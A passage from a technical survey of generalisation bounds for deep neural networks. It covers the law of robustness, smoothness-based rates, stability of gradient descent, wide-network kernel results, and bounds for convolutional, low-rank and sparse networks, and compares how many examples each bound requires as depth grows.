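The spikes have a small average gradient but a very large Lipschitz constant. According to the law of robustness, a model with too few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy labels. Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured in 2021 that if a network with one hidden layer of w units fits n random labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/w). A smooth fit would then need about one hidden unit per example, whereas in high dimensions far fewer can be enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

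Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with p parameters. If it fits the training data better than the noise in the labels should allow, by an amount ε in mean squared error, then its Lipschitz constant M satisfies

M ≥ c · ε · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With p about wd, this gives the conjectured rate for one hidden layer. The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, that the output changes gradually with them, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as Gaussian vectors of typical norm 1 do. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant M is nearly constant in high dimensions. It differs from its average by more than t with a probability of at most about exp(−dt²/M²), ignoring constants.

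For random labels of +1 and −1, the proof idea starts with a single function. At least one of the two labels is at least 1 away from the function's average, so the function comes close to that label with probability only about exp(−d/M²). To fit the data, it must do so on about half of the n examples, which has probability about exp(−nd/M²). A class with p parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/M², which rearranges to the law.

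A network needs about n parameters to fit the labels of n training examples, but about nd to fit them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million.

This factor of d depends on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) weakens isoperimetry to allow heavier tails. The same rate then holds as long as the number of parameters, including a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For much larger models, the theorem guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10, and for some input distributions this weaker rate is correct. Peter notes that Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, obtained a bound of order ε√(n/p) for arbitrary bounded inputs. This bound does not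 contain d, so it does not show that a smooth fit needs more parameters than any other fit.

The law can also fail without a limit on the size of the parameters, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks of depth 3 with very large weights that violate it. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that no limit is needed at depth 2. This confirms the conjecture, up to the square root of a logarithm, for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations.

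Shmalo's proof constructs a cover of the set of functions instead of the set of weights. Each hidden unit creates a kink along a hyperplane, and units with the same hyperplane can be merged. At a typical point on a kink, every other unit is locally linear and cannot cancel the change in slope. A function with Lipschitz constant M can change its slope by at most 2M, so the coefficient of each kink is at most 2M when inputs range over a ball, however large the original weights were. A stronger version of the theorem depends on the number of distinct kinks instead of the number of hidden units, so redundant units do not weaken it. The conjecture remains open for general activations, and it is unknown whether the logarithm is necessary.

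In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, because rescaling a classifier's scores changes the Lipschitz constant but not the predictions. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels with about n parameters has a small average distance, and that a large distance again requires about nd parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, measures of this kind and test accuracy both increased with width, while norm-based measures were largely uninformative. The law therefore offers a reason why larger networks could do better, but it applies only when the labels contain noise, and it does not distinguish parameters in extra layers from those in wider ones.

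### What still depends on architecture

The law can also serve as a generalisation bound. The same argument shows that a class with p parameters and Lipschitz constants of at most M has a Rademacher complexity of order M√(p/(nd)), plus a term of order 1/√n. The table compares this with the other bounds on the example network, assuming that its 1,024-dimensional inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For the Jacobian bound, we assume a smooth activation with the same norms. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

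| Bound | Examples required | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spectral bounds | L³ · w · 10 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁷ |
| Jacobians on the training data | at least L⁹ · w · 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| All-layer margin | L³ · w · 10 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁷ |
| Lipschitz constant and parameter count | L · w²/d | 5.1 × 10³ | 1.0 × 10⁴ |

The Jacobian bound is loose here because the product of spectral norms is already 1, so replacing it brings no improvement and multiplies the bound by L³. The replacement helps only if the product exceeds about L³. At depth L = 10, this threshold is 1,000, which corresponds to a spectral norm of about 2 per matrix, a typical value for random initial weights.

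The all-layer margin does not have this drawback. Small perturbations with a combined size of m can move the example network's output by at most about √L · m, so the margin is at least of order 1/√L. Together with the sum of L layer complexities, this gives the same L^(3/2) as the spectral bounds. If every spectral norm rose to 1.5 but the all-layer margins stayed the same, the requirement at depth 10 would rise only to about 2.3 × 10⁷, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁰ for the spectral bounds. We can learn whether the margins stay the same only after training, so we cannot use the formula to predict the effect of adding a layer.

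The values in the last row grow only linearly with depth, through the number of parameters, but they are misleadingly small. Peter's version of the law includes a constant of 1/512, which would multiply the number of examples by about 260,000. The logarithm contains the sensitivity of the output to the weights, which can grow exponentially with depth if the spectral norms are allowed to exceed 1. This would add another factor of L. Dividing by d also assumes that the inputs vary in all 1,024 dimensions. If they had only 20 effective dimensions, the requirement would be about 260,000 examples at depth 5 and 520,000 at depth 10, even without the constant.

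## What architecture do bounds require when the target or the training loss is smooth?

The bounds so far use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how sensitive its output is to its inputs. Other guarantees assume that the target function behind the labels is smooth, or that the training loss is smooth as a function of the weights. Most of these guarantees hold only for networks of a prescribed depth or width.

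### The classical rate

Suppose each label is f*(x) plus random noise, where x lies in the d-dimensional unit cube. The error is the average squared difference between the trained network and the target f*. The target has Hölder smoothness β if it meets two conditions, where k is the largest integer strictly below β. All its partial derivatives up to order k must exist and be bounded by a fixed constant, and its derivatives of order k may differ between two inputs by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs raised to the power β − k. For example, a target with β = 1 is Lipschitz, and one with β = 2 has Lipschitz first derivatives.

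A simple method shows how smoothness and dimension interact. Divide the cube into N small cubes and fit a polynomial in each. The small cubes have sides of length N^(−1/d), so the best polynomials miss the target by about N^(−β/d). Noise adds a squared error of about N/n, because n examples have to determine N polynomials. The two squared errors balance at N = n^(d/(2β+d)), where both equal

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

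Charles Stone showed in 1982 that no method can improve on this rate for all targets of smoothness β. The table gives the rate for β = 2, ignoring constants. The last row uses the dimension of CIFAR-10 images.

| Dimension d | Rate | Examples for an error of 0.01 | Factor in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | 316 | 2.4 |
| 10 | n^(−0.29) | 10⁷ | 11 |
| 100 | n^(−0.038) | 10⁵² | 67 million |
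| 3,072 | n^(−0.0013) | 10¹⁵³⁸ | 3 × 10²³¹ |

Deep ReLU networks with a suitable architecture attain this rate. But *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) points out that they still suffer from the curse of dimensionality unless the target satisfies further assumptions.

### Targets composed of simple functions

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, assumes that the target is a composition of functions that each depend on few variables. For example, a target with eight inputs might use four functions to combine the inputs in pairs, two more to combine the results in pairs, and a last one to produce the output. If all seven functions have smoothness 2, the rate is n^(−4/(4+2)) = n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/3) for a general target with eight inputs and the same smoothness.

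The functions at different levels may also differ in smoothness. An error at one level passes through all later functions, and a function with smoothness below 1 can magnify it. The square root, for example, turns an error of 0.0001 near zero into 0.01. Let level i have smoothness β_i and at most t_i variables per function. Its effective smoothness β_i* is β_i multiplied by min(β, 1) for every later level, and the slowest level determines the overall rate:

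φ = max over i of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

Schmidt-Hieber proves that no method can improve on the rate φ as long as later levels do not add dimensions. He also considers targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α of at most 1. For these, he shows that wavelet estimators converge no faster than n^(−2α/(2α+d)), while networks reach n^(−2α/(2α+1)) up to logarithmic factors.

The proof determines the architecture by imitating the method with small cubes. Polynomials require multiplication, and a network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). Squares can come from Telgarsky's tent map T, since for x between 0 and 1

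x − x² = T(x)/4 + T(T(x))/16 + T(T(T(x)))/64 + …

Each extra layer adds a term and divides the remaining error by four, so reaching an error of 1/n requires a depth of order log n. Handling N cubes requires a width of order N and about N log n non-zero weights.

The number of non-zero weights, s, also determines the effect of noise. Schmidt-Hieber covers the class of networks with s non-zero weights, all between −1 and 1. A small error in a weight can grow exponentially with depth, so the cover must specify each weight to a number of digits proportional to L. The logarithm of the covering number is then of order s·L·log n, and the noise adds an error of order s·L·log n / n. Ignoring L and the logarithms, this error balances the approximation error when N = nφ. The table shows the resulting conditions for the target with eight inputs and n = 50,000, ignoring constants in the last two rows.

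| Quantity | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | at least log₂ n · Σ log₂(4 max(t_i, β_i)) | 141 |
| Width | at least of order nφ | 37 |
| Non-zero weights | of order nφ log n | 400 |

If the training loss is close enough to the smallest possible in this class, the error is at most of order φ·L·log² n. The bound does not establish whether gradient descent gets that close. The width may be much larger than 37, so the network can have more weights than training examples, but most of the weights must be zero.

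The theorem describes what happens as n grows, and its numbers are not informative for 50,000 examples. With that many examples, φ is 0.0007 but φ·L·log² n is about 12, whereas always predicting zero has an error of at most 1 if the target lies between −1 and 1. The constants are also large, and the proof's explicit limit on non-zero weights is about 360 million for each of the seven functions. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to minimise the constants, and he regards the factor L·log² n as a likely artefact of the proof.

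He concludes that networks should become deeper as the sample grows. In the example, doubling n adds nine layers to the required minimum. But the minimum depth is a condition for an upper bound, so it does not show that a shallower network would do worse. We also cannot learn from the theorem how adding layers would affect a given network. The theorem gives no guarantee below the minimum depth, and above it the bound grows in proportion to L. In the proof, the surplus layers only copy their input.

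### Limits on the weights instead of sparsity

Ordinary training does not set most weights to zero, so newer work limits the size of the weights instead. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* measures each layer by the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, and requires the product of these sums over the layers to be at most K. It uses Rademacher complexity to prove a lower bound on the error of such networks in approximating smooth targets. Functions of smoothness β can match random signs on a grid of n points in d dimensions with bumps of height n^(−β/d), while the Rademacher complexity of the networks is at most about K/√n. If the bumps are higher than K/√n, the networks cannot closely approximate all of these functions. For d > 2β, the best choice of n gives an error of at least order K^(−2β/(d−2β)), ignoring factors that depend on depth.

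*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) proves upper bounds on the approximation error of networks with a limited product of Frobenius norms. For β = 2 and ten inputs, the guaranteed error is of order K^(−0.036). The random-sign argument also works for Frobenius norms, but it rules out only errors below order K^(−0.67), which leaves a wide gap between the guaranteed error and what may be possible.

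The learning theorem of Huang and colleagues covers networks of any width above a threshold, with a depth that depends on the target but not on n. For the target with eight inputs, the depth is 18 hidden layers and the error falls like n^(−1/14). This is slower than Schmidt-Hieber's n^(−2/3) and even than the classical n^(−1/3), which doesn't use the target's structure. For trees of the same kind with 128 or more inputs, the theorem improves on the classical rate. The rate is slow partly because the noise term comes from the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which shrinks only like K/√n. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that neither part of their analysis is known to be sharp.

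The limit on the norms is also strict. For the target with eight inputs, K must be of order n^(3/7), which is about 100 for 50,000 examples. The product of the norms of 19 weight matrices like those in the example network would be about 3 × 10⁹.

The two theorems prescribe different depths for the same target, 141 and 18 layers, because they measure complexity differently. One theorem counts non-zero weights, which favours deep networks because they compute squares with few units. The other uses a product of norms, which penalises depth, so Huang and colleagues compute squares with wide, shallow networks.

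### Stability of the training algorithm

A smooth training loss allows another kind of guarantee, which depends on the training algorithm instead of a class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable at level ε if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most ε, averaged over the algorithm's randomness.

We can show that stability limits the generalisation gap by comparing two networks. The first is trained on n examples, and the second on the same examples with the i-th replaced by a fresh one, z. Since the second network was trained on z, its loss on z is, on average, the same as the first network's loss on its own i-th example. The first network was not trained on z, so its loss on z is, on average, its expected loss. By stability, the two losses on z differ by at most ε, so the average training loss and the average expected loss also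 differ by at most ε.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable if the loss is smooth enough. They assume that a change in the weights changes the loss on any example by at most G times its size, and the gradient by at most H times its size. The constant H limits the curvature of the loss. Now run the algorithm on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same random choices, and follow the distance between the two sets of weights. At each step of size α, there are two cases:

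- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. The gradients differ only because the weights do, so the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + αH. If the loss is convex and α is at most 2/H, it does not grow at all.
- With probability 1/n, the runs use different examples, which adds at most 2αG to the distance.

For convex losses, the gap is therefore at most 2G²/n times the sum of the step sizes. For other losses, the factors 1 + αH multiply and could become very large. Hardt and colleagues limit them with step sizes of at most c/t at step t, and with the observation that the runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. This usually takes a large part of the first pass through the data, and by then the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1 and T steps, the gap is on average at most

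(1 + 1/(Hc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(Hc+1)) · T^(Hc/(Hc+1)).

With 50,000 examples, 100 passes and 2cG² = 1, the bound is 0.09 if Hc = 1 but about 24 if Hc = 9, so it is informative only for small steps or a nearly flat loss. For given G and H, it also does not depend on the labels, which is the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in uniform stability.

Depth and width do not appear in the formula, but they affect G and H. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight matrix can be as large as the product of the spectral norms of all the others. At depth 10, if each of these nine norms is 1.5, the product is about 38.

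### Kinks, and how width smooths them

For ReLU networks, no finite H exists. Take a single unit with weight v, input 1 and label 1, and let the loss be ½(φ(v) − 1)². The gradient is v − 1 for positive v and zero for negative v. Suppose one run has reached v = 0.001 and the other v = −0.001. After a step of size 0.1 on the same example, the first weight is about 0.1 and the second has not moved, so the distance between them has grown 51-fold. If both runs continue on this example, the first run's output approaches 1, while the second's stays at 0.

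In a very wide network, each unit has little influence on the output, and only a small proportion of units cross their kinks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose weights start as random numbers with standard deviation 1, and multiplies each layer's output by √(2/w). With one hidden layer and inputs of norm 1, each unit receives a number of typical size 1.

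Suppose training moves the weight matrix by R in spectral norm. The vector of inputs to the w units then changes by at most R in length. A unit's input can change sign only if it started within τ of zero or changed by more than τ. About τw units meet the first condition and at most R²/τ² meet the second. Setting τ = (R²/w)^(1/3) makes these counts equal, so the proportion of units whose input changes sign is of order (R²/w)^(1/3). For R = 1, this is about 10% at width 1,024 and 1% at width one million.

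The crossings change the output by at most about R^(4/3)/w^(1/6), compared with a network in which every unit stays on its side of the kink. For deep networks, Li and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with an extra factor of L^(8/3). Near its initial weights, a wide enough ReLU network is therefore almost linear in its weights, and common losses are almost convex. But making the deviation from linearity ten times smaller takes a million times the width. With a smooth activation, the deviation shrinks like 1/√w, so 100 times the width is enough.

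### Two rates for gradient descent

A model that is exactly linear in its weights has fixed features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these features for two inputs, and training the linear model is a classical kernel method. Li and colleagues assume that this model can separate the two classes with margin γ, using a weight change of total Frobenius norm 1. They then bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks that gradient descent can reach.

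*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with smooth, bounded activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. It proves that a wide network stays close to the kernel method throughout training and therefore achieves the same rate. The rate holds if 2r + κ exceeds 1, where r measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel and κ, between 0 and 1, measures the kernel's capacity. No method can improve on this rate under these assumptions.

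The table omits logarithmic factors, except in the last row. L is the number of layers that gradient descent trains, which excludes the output layer because both papers fix its weights. C ≥ 1 is a constant that depends on the activation, and η is the step size.

| | Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | smooth and bounded |
| Task | classification, logistic loss | regression, squared loss |
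| Error | L⁶/(nγ²) | C^(L·max(r,1)) · n^(−2r/(2r+κ)) |
| Width required | n³ · L¹⁶ · d/γ⁸ | C^L · d · n^((2r+4)/(2r+κ)) |
| Distance the weights move in T steps | of order (log T)/γ | at most 2√(ηT) |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the faster 1/n rate assumes that the classes are separable. Li and colleagues improve on earlier work for deep networks, in which the error either fell only like 1/√n or grew exponentially with depth. They avoid the exponential factor by controlling the hidden layers on a finite set of inputs that covers the input sphere. This set's size is exponential in L, but the required width depends on it only through its logarithm.

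Even so, the dependence on depth is strong. With γ = 1, about the largest possible value, and 50,000 examples, the term L⁶/(nγ²) is 0.31 for five trained layers and 20 for ten, compared with a logistic loss of 0.69 for a classifier that guesses. With 1,024-dimensional inputs, the required width is about 2 × 10²⁸ for five layers and 65,536 times as large for ten. Li and colleagues list only L¹⁶/γ⁸ when they compare their width requirement with earlier work, but their theorem on expected loss also contains the factor n³d.

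For smooth activations, with r = ½ and κ = 1, the error falls like 1/√n and the required width is C^L · d · n^(5/2), or about 6 × 10¹⁴ · C^L for the same data. The factor C^L grows exponentially with depth, but at first it grows more slowly than L¹⁶. If C were 2, L¹⁶ would be larger up to about 108 layers.

In both results, the limit on how far the weights move does not grow with the width. Each square weight matrix starts with a Frobenius norm of about w, so training changes it by only a tiny proportion. Both papers start with pairs of identical units in the last hidden layer, whose output weights are equal and opposite. The initial output is therefore zero for every input, and so are its derivatives with respect to the weights in all earlier layers. To a first approximation, only the last hidden layer learns, and the earlier layers supply random features. Li and colleagues remark that other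 initialisations would not affect their main results. Zhou and colleagues describe guarantees for networks that learn their features as an important open problem.

The result for ReLU networks passes a test with random labels that uniform stability fails. If the labels are random, the margin γ is at most of order 1/√n, by the same calculation that bounds the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors. The bound L⁶/(nγ²) is then at least of order L⁶, so it does not falsely guarantee a small error.

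Neither paper tests the dependence on depth. Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 units on an artificial problem in which the label depends on two of d inputs. The test error was about 0.15·d²/n. This matches the predicted dependence on d and n, even though the theorem requires a much larger width. Zhou and colleagues trained networks of widths 64 to 512 on five-dimensional inputs. Wider networks stayed closer to the kernel method in both their predictions during training and their test error.

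### Networks with the smallest weights that fit the data

El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* that stability bounds for gradient descent are typically vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds n, which is usually necessary for a network to fit its data exactly. The bounds also require the weights of two runs to stay close, although very different weights can compute the same function. The paper therefore ignores the path of training and studies an idealised end point, the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that output every label, +1 or −1, exactly. This analysis needs no limit on the curvature of the loss.

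They use a weaker form of stability, in which replacing one training example changes the output on a new input by at most ε with high probability. The whole network is stable under three conditions:

- Some network with Frobenius norms of at most B in every layer fits the data, and B does not grow with n.
- In one layer k, the weight matrix is close to rank 1, meaning that the ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at most 1 + aε for a constant a.
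- The part of the network before layer k is stable, as measured by the single number that it passes on through the main direction of that matrix.

The second condition matters because a matrix of rank 1 passes on only one number. Without biases, the later layers can only multiply that number by one slope if it is positive and by another if it is negative. Two networks whose training sets differ in one example must produce the same labels on the shared examples, so if they pass on similar numbers, their slopes must be similar too. The number also cannot be close to zero, because the later layers would then need large weights to reach ±1, and the total norm would not be minimal.

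If the matrix is not close to rank 1, the later layers can make the network unstable. El Harzli and colleagues construct a data distribution for which the early part of the minimum-norm network is stable, but replacing one example changes the final output by more than a fixed constant.

Their theorem does not establish that the early part of a trained network is stable, and its bound still depends strongly on depth. The change in the output is at most of order

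(1 + B^(2L−k+1) + a·B^(3L−k+1)) · ε.

B cannot be below 1, because the inputs have norm at most 1 and the outputs must reach ±1. With B = 2, k = 2 and a matrix of exactly rank 1, the factor multiplying ε is about 500 at depth 5 and 500,000 at depth 10. The example network does not meet the second condition, because the ratio of its norms is √10 in every layer.

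## Do bounds for convolutional, low-rank or sparse networks escape the cost of depth?

Parameter counting ignores structure such as the low rank of the example network's weight matrices, and norm-based bounds reflect this structure only through the size of the norms. Other bounds count only the parameters needed to describe the network, which can be few if its filters repeat, its matrices have low rank, most of its weights are zero or its hidden layers use few directions. Several of these bounds avoid growing exponentially with depth, but nearly all still grow with every added layer.

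### What convolution saves

A convolutional layer moves a small filter across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write such a layer as a matrix. A 2×2 filter fits into a 3×4 image at six positions, so the matrix has 6 rows and 12 columns. A fully connected layer of this size has 72 weights. In the convolutional layer, each output depends on only four pixels, which leaves 24 non-zero entries, and all six rows share the same four weights, so the layer has only four independent weights.

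The reduction in weights is far greater for larger layers. Suppose a layer uses 3×3 filters to map one 32×32 grid to another, with 64 numbers, called channels, at each position in both grids. A fully connected layer between these grids would have 4.3 billion weights. Connecting each output only to nearby inputs divides this by about 114, and sharing weights across positions divides it by another 1,024, which leaves 36,864.

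Bounds based on products of Frobenius norms lose most of this advantage. The matrix repeats the filters at 1,024 positions, so its Frobenius norm is about 32 times that of the filters. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* that each layer multiplies the bound by such a factor, so the bound grows exponentially with depth even when the filters are small.

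In 2020, Long and Sedghi avoided a factor of the product of the layers' spectral norms by counting each filter weight once. As Ledent and colleagues state the result, a network with L layers and p weights requires about νLp examples if every layer's spectral norm is at most 1 + ν. The product is then at most (1 + ν)^L, but it affects only how precisely a cover must specify the weights, so it enters the bound through its logarithm, which is at most νL. For layers of equal size, the number of examples grows like L² if ν is fixed, and like L if ν is at most 1/L.

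Galanti and colleagues instead keep the norms and peel off layers, but follow one position at a time. With a 3×3 filter, each position reads nine positions in the layer below. The squared lengths of nine vectors add up to at most nine times the largest, so each step costs the norm of the filters and a factor of √9. In the form that Ledent and colleagues give, the number of examples required is

L · k^L · (product of the filters' Frobenius norms)² · C²,

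divided by the squared margin. Here k is the number of positions that each position reads, and C is the largest norm of any input patch that a filter covers.

This result holds even without weight sharing, when the filters differ from one position to the next, as long as their norms stay within the same limit. Local connections are therefore enough for the guarantee, although removing weight sharing would make the parameter count 1,024 times larger.

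The table compares the bounds for identical layers like the one above, assuming that the filters of each layer have a Frobenius norm of 1, the inputs have norm 1 and the margin is 1. It ignores constants, logarithms and the edges of the image.

| Bound | Examples required | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, full matrices | L · 1,024^L | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| Galanti and colleagues | L · 9^L | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
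| Long and Sedghi | L² · 36,864 | 9.2 × 10⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁶ |

Peeling requires fewer examples than counting for networks of up to five layers, and more for networks of six or more. C² would offset the growth of k^L with depth if the patches never overlapped and the image's norm of 1 were spread evenly over its positions. L layers would then cover an image with k^L positions, so C² would be k/k^L and the product k^L C² would be k at any depth. With overlapping 3×3 filters, however, ten layers make k^L about 3.5 billion for an image with only 1,024 positions.

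Galanti and colleagues describe their bound as almost non-vacuous for convolutional networks on simple classification problems. They trained these networks with weight decay, weight normalisation and a squared loss, which all help keep the norms small. But the theorem does not imply that norms will be small or that depth helps. With one channel, a filter that averages nine pixels has norm 1/3, which cancels the layer's factor of √9 in the bound. A filter that copies one pixel has norm 1, so adding a layer that changes nothing multiplies the number of examples the bound requires by nine.

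### Why weight decay favours low rank

Low rank is different from convolution because it can result from training instead of the design of the network. The clearest case is a network without activations, which computes a single matrix A = B_L⋯B₁ with singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. If the hidden layers are wide enough, Ongie and Parhi's formula for the cost of this matrix under weight decay amounts to

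smallest possible ‖B₁‖²_F + … + ‖B_L‖²_F = L · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …).

The sum in brackets is the Schatten 2/L quasi-norm of A, raised to the power 2/L.

The value is attainable. The matrix A is a rotation, followed by a stretch by σᵢ along each axis and another rotation. If each of the L layers stretches axis i by σᵢ^(1/L), and the first and last layers also include the rotations, then the layers multiply to A and each has a squared Frobenius norm of Σσᵢ^(2/L).

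No other choice of layers does better. By a classical inequality of Alfred Horn, for every p > 0,

Σᵢ σᵢ(A)^p ≤ Σᵢ σᵢ(B₁)^p ⋯ σᵢ(B_L)^p.

When p = 2/L, each product on the right is the geometric mean of the L numbers σᵢ(B_j)². The geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean, and summing these arithmetic means over i gives the average squared Frobenius norm of the layers. Multiplying by L gives the result.

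Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.01. At depth 2, they contribute 1 and 0.01 to the sum in brackets. The smaller value contributes 0.40 at depth 10 and 0.91 at depth 100. As depth grows, the sum approaches 2, the rank of A, so weight decay favours removing the negligible direction.

Ledent and colleagues turn this into a generalisation bound. For a deep linear network with d inputs and c classes, the number of examples required is about (c + d) times the average squared Frobenius norm of the layers, if the inputs and the margin have constant size. For the best choice of layers, this approaches (c + d) · rank(A) as L grows. The bound has no separate factor for depth, while the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues has a factor of L³ for the same network. However, adding layers to a linear network does not let it compute any new functions.

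The evidence for ReLU networks is less direct. Under certain conditions, the rank of the hidden layers' outputs approaches the smallest dimension that can represent the data as depth grows. However, the bound of Ledent and colleagues requires low-rank weights, and they acknowledge that most of the evidence concerns outputs. If a layer's outputs on the training data span only r dimensions, a matrix of rank at most r could replace the next weight matrix without changing the network's outputs on those examples, but the two matrices may give different results on new inputs.

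### Between counting and norms

Trained matrices rarely have exact low rank, but many of their singular values may be small. Ledent and colleagues therefore split each matrix at a threshold τ. The part with singular values above τ has low rank, so they cover it by counting parameters. The rest has a small Frobenius norm, so they cover it with a norm-based argument. For a w×w matrix with Schatten quasi-norm K of order p, at most (K/τ)^p singular values exceed τ. For inputs of norm 1 and accuracy ε, the logarithms of the two covering numbers are, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

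w · (K/τ)^p and w · τ²/ε².

A higher threshold makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The two are equal when τ^(p+2) = K^p ε², and their total is then of order w · (K/ε)^(2p/(p+2)).

In the bound for the whole network, each layer has its own p between 0 and 2, and we can choose it after training. The product of the spectral norms, S, affects the number of examples required through the power 2p/(p+2). This power is 1 at p = 2 and 0 at p = 0, compared with 2 in the spectral bounds. At p = 0, the requirement becomes

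L · Σ_j (w_j + w_{j−1}) · rank(W_j),

where w_j is the width of layer j. For equal widths and ranks, this is of order L²wr. One factor of L counts the layers, and the other comes from the logarithm of S. Ledent and colleagues leave open whether the second factor is necessary when every spectral norm is 1.

For the example network, the low-rank requirement of L²wr is about 0.26 million examples at depth 5 and 1.0 million at depth 10. This is 102 times fewer than parameter counting requires and L times fewer than the spectral bounds require. If the spectral norms rose to 1.5, the low-rank requirement would stay at the same order, unlike that of the spectral bounds. Even without the constants, 0.26 million is about five times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

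Low rank does not help every kind of proof this much. In 2025, Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio combined low rank with peeling. According to Ledent and colleagues, the resulting bound includes a factor of C^L, where C is a constant of at least 11. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a more careful proof could remove this factor.

The theorem of Ledent and colleagues holds for all weights, but its bound is small only if the measured ranks are small. On MNIST, they encouraged low rank by adding four linear layers before each of three nonlinear hidden layers and using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers and limited every spectral norm to 1. On both datasets, their bounds grew more slowly with width than earlier ones. The measured generalisation gap stayed roughly constant on MNIST.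 The wider networks had more pronounced low-rank structure, though smaller layers did not always have it.

These comparisons leave out constants and logarithms, and Ledent and colleagues say that the bounds are vacuous for large networks. Their experiments varied only the width, so they do not show how adding nonlinear layers affects the ranks. Under the formula, doubling the depth at constant width lowers the bound only if the average rank falls to less than a quarter of its original value.

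### Counting the weights that are not zero

A matrix can have high rank and still be simple if most of its entries are zero. For such matrices, Nong and Ledent prove that the gap is at most of order

√( L · (number of non-zero weights) / n ) + L/√n,

ignoring logarithms and a small term for δ. We do not need to know in advance which weights will be non-zero. There are at most w^(2h) ways to place h non-zero entries in a w×w matrix, so covering all the possibilities adds only about 2h·log w to the logarithm of the covering number. The product of depth and non-zero weights also appears in Schmidt-Hieber's analysis of smooth targets, but there the number of non-zero weights is fixed in advance.

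Nong and Ledent extend the bound to matrices with many small entries. They split these matrices as in the low-rank case, but apply the threshold to individual weights instead of singular values.

Sparsity and low rank don't imply each other. A 1,024×1,024 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has only 1,024 non-zero weights but has rank 1,024, so its parameter count in the low-rank bound is about a million. For a matrix of the same size with rank 1 and no zero entries, the count is about a thousand in the low-rank bound and about a million in the sparse bound.

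The singular values of the example network do not determine how many of its weights are zero, so the table includes two versions, one with ten 1s on the diagonal of each matrix and one with no zero weights. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Examples required | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | L²w² | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| Low rank | L² · w · 10 | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
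| Non-zero weights, ten per matrix | L² · 10 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Non-zero weights, no zeros | L²w² | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |

All four requirements quadruple when the depth doubles. As with rank, the bound falls only if the average number of non-zero weights per matrix drops to less than a quarter of its previous value. The theorem does not imply that training deeper networks reduces the average this much.

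Nong and Ledent's experiments do not test it either. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers of width 400 to 1,000, and penalised the square roots of the absolute weights to make many weights small. Both the sparse and the low-rank bound were much smaller than a parameter count and depended less on width. When Nong and Ledent replaced part of the product of norms with activations measured on the training data, the best choice of p moved from pure parameter counting towards norms. The comparison again leaves out logarithms, and the bounds remain vacuous for networks of realistic size.

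Sparsity of the activations is a separate property. According to Nong and Ledent, a 2023 bound by Muthukumar and Sulam replaces the width with the largest number of units active in any layer on any one example. It improves on the PAC-Bayes bound when few units are active at once, but it still contains a product of norms.

### The directions that learned features use

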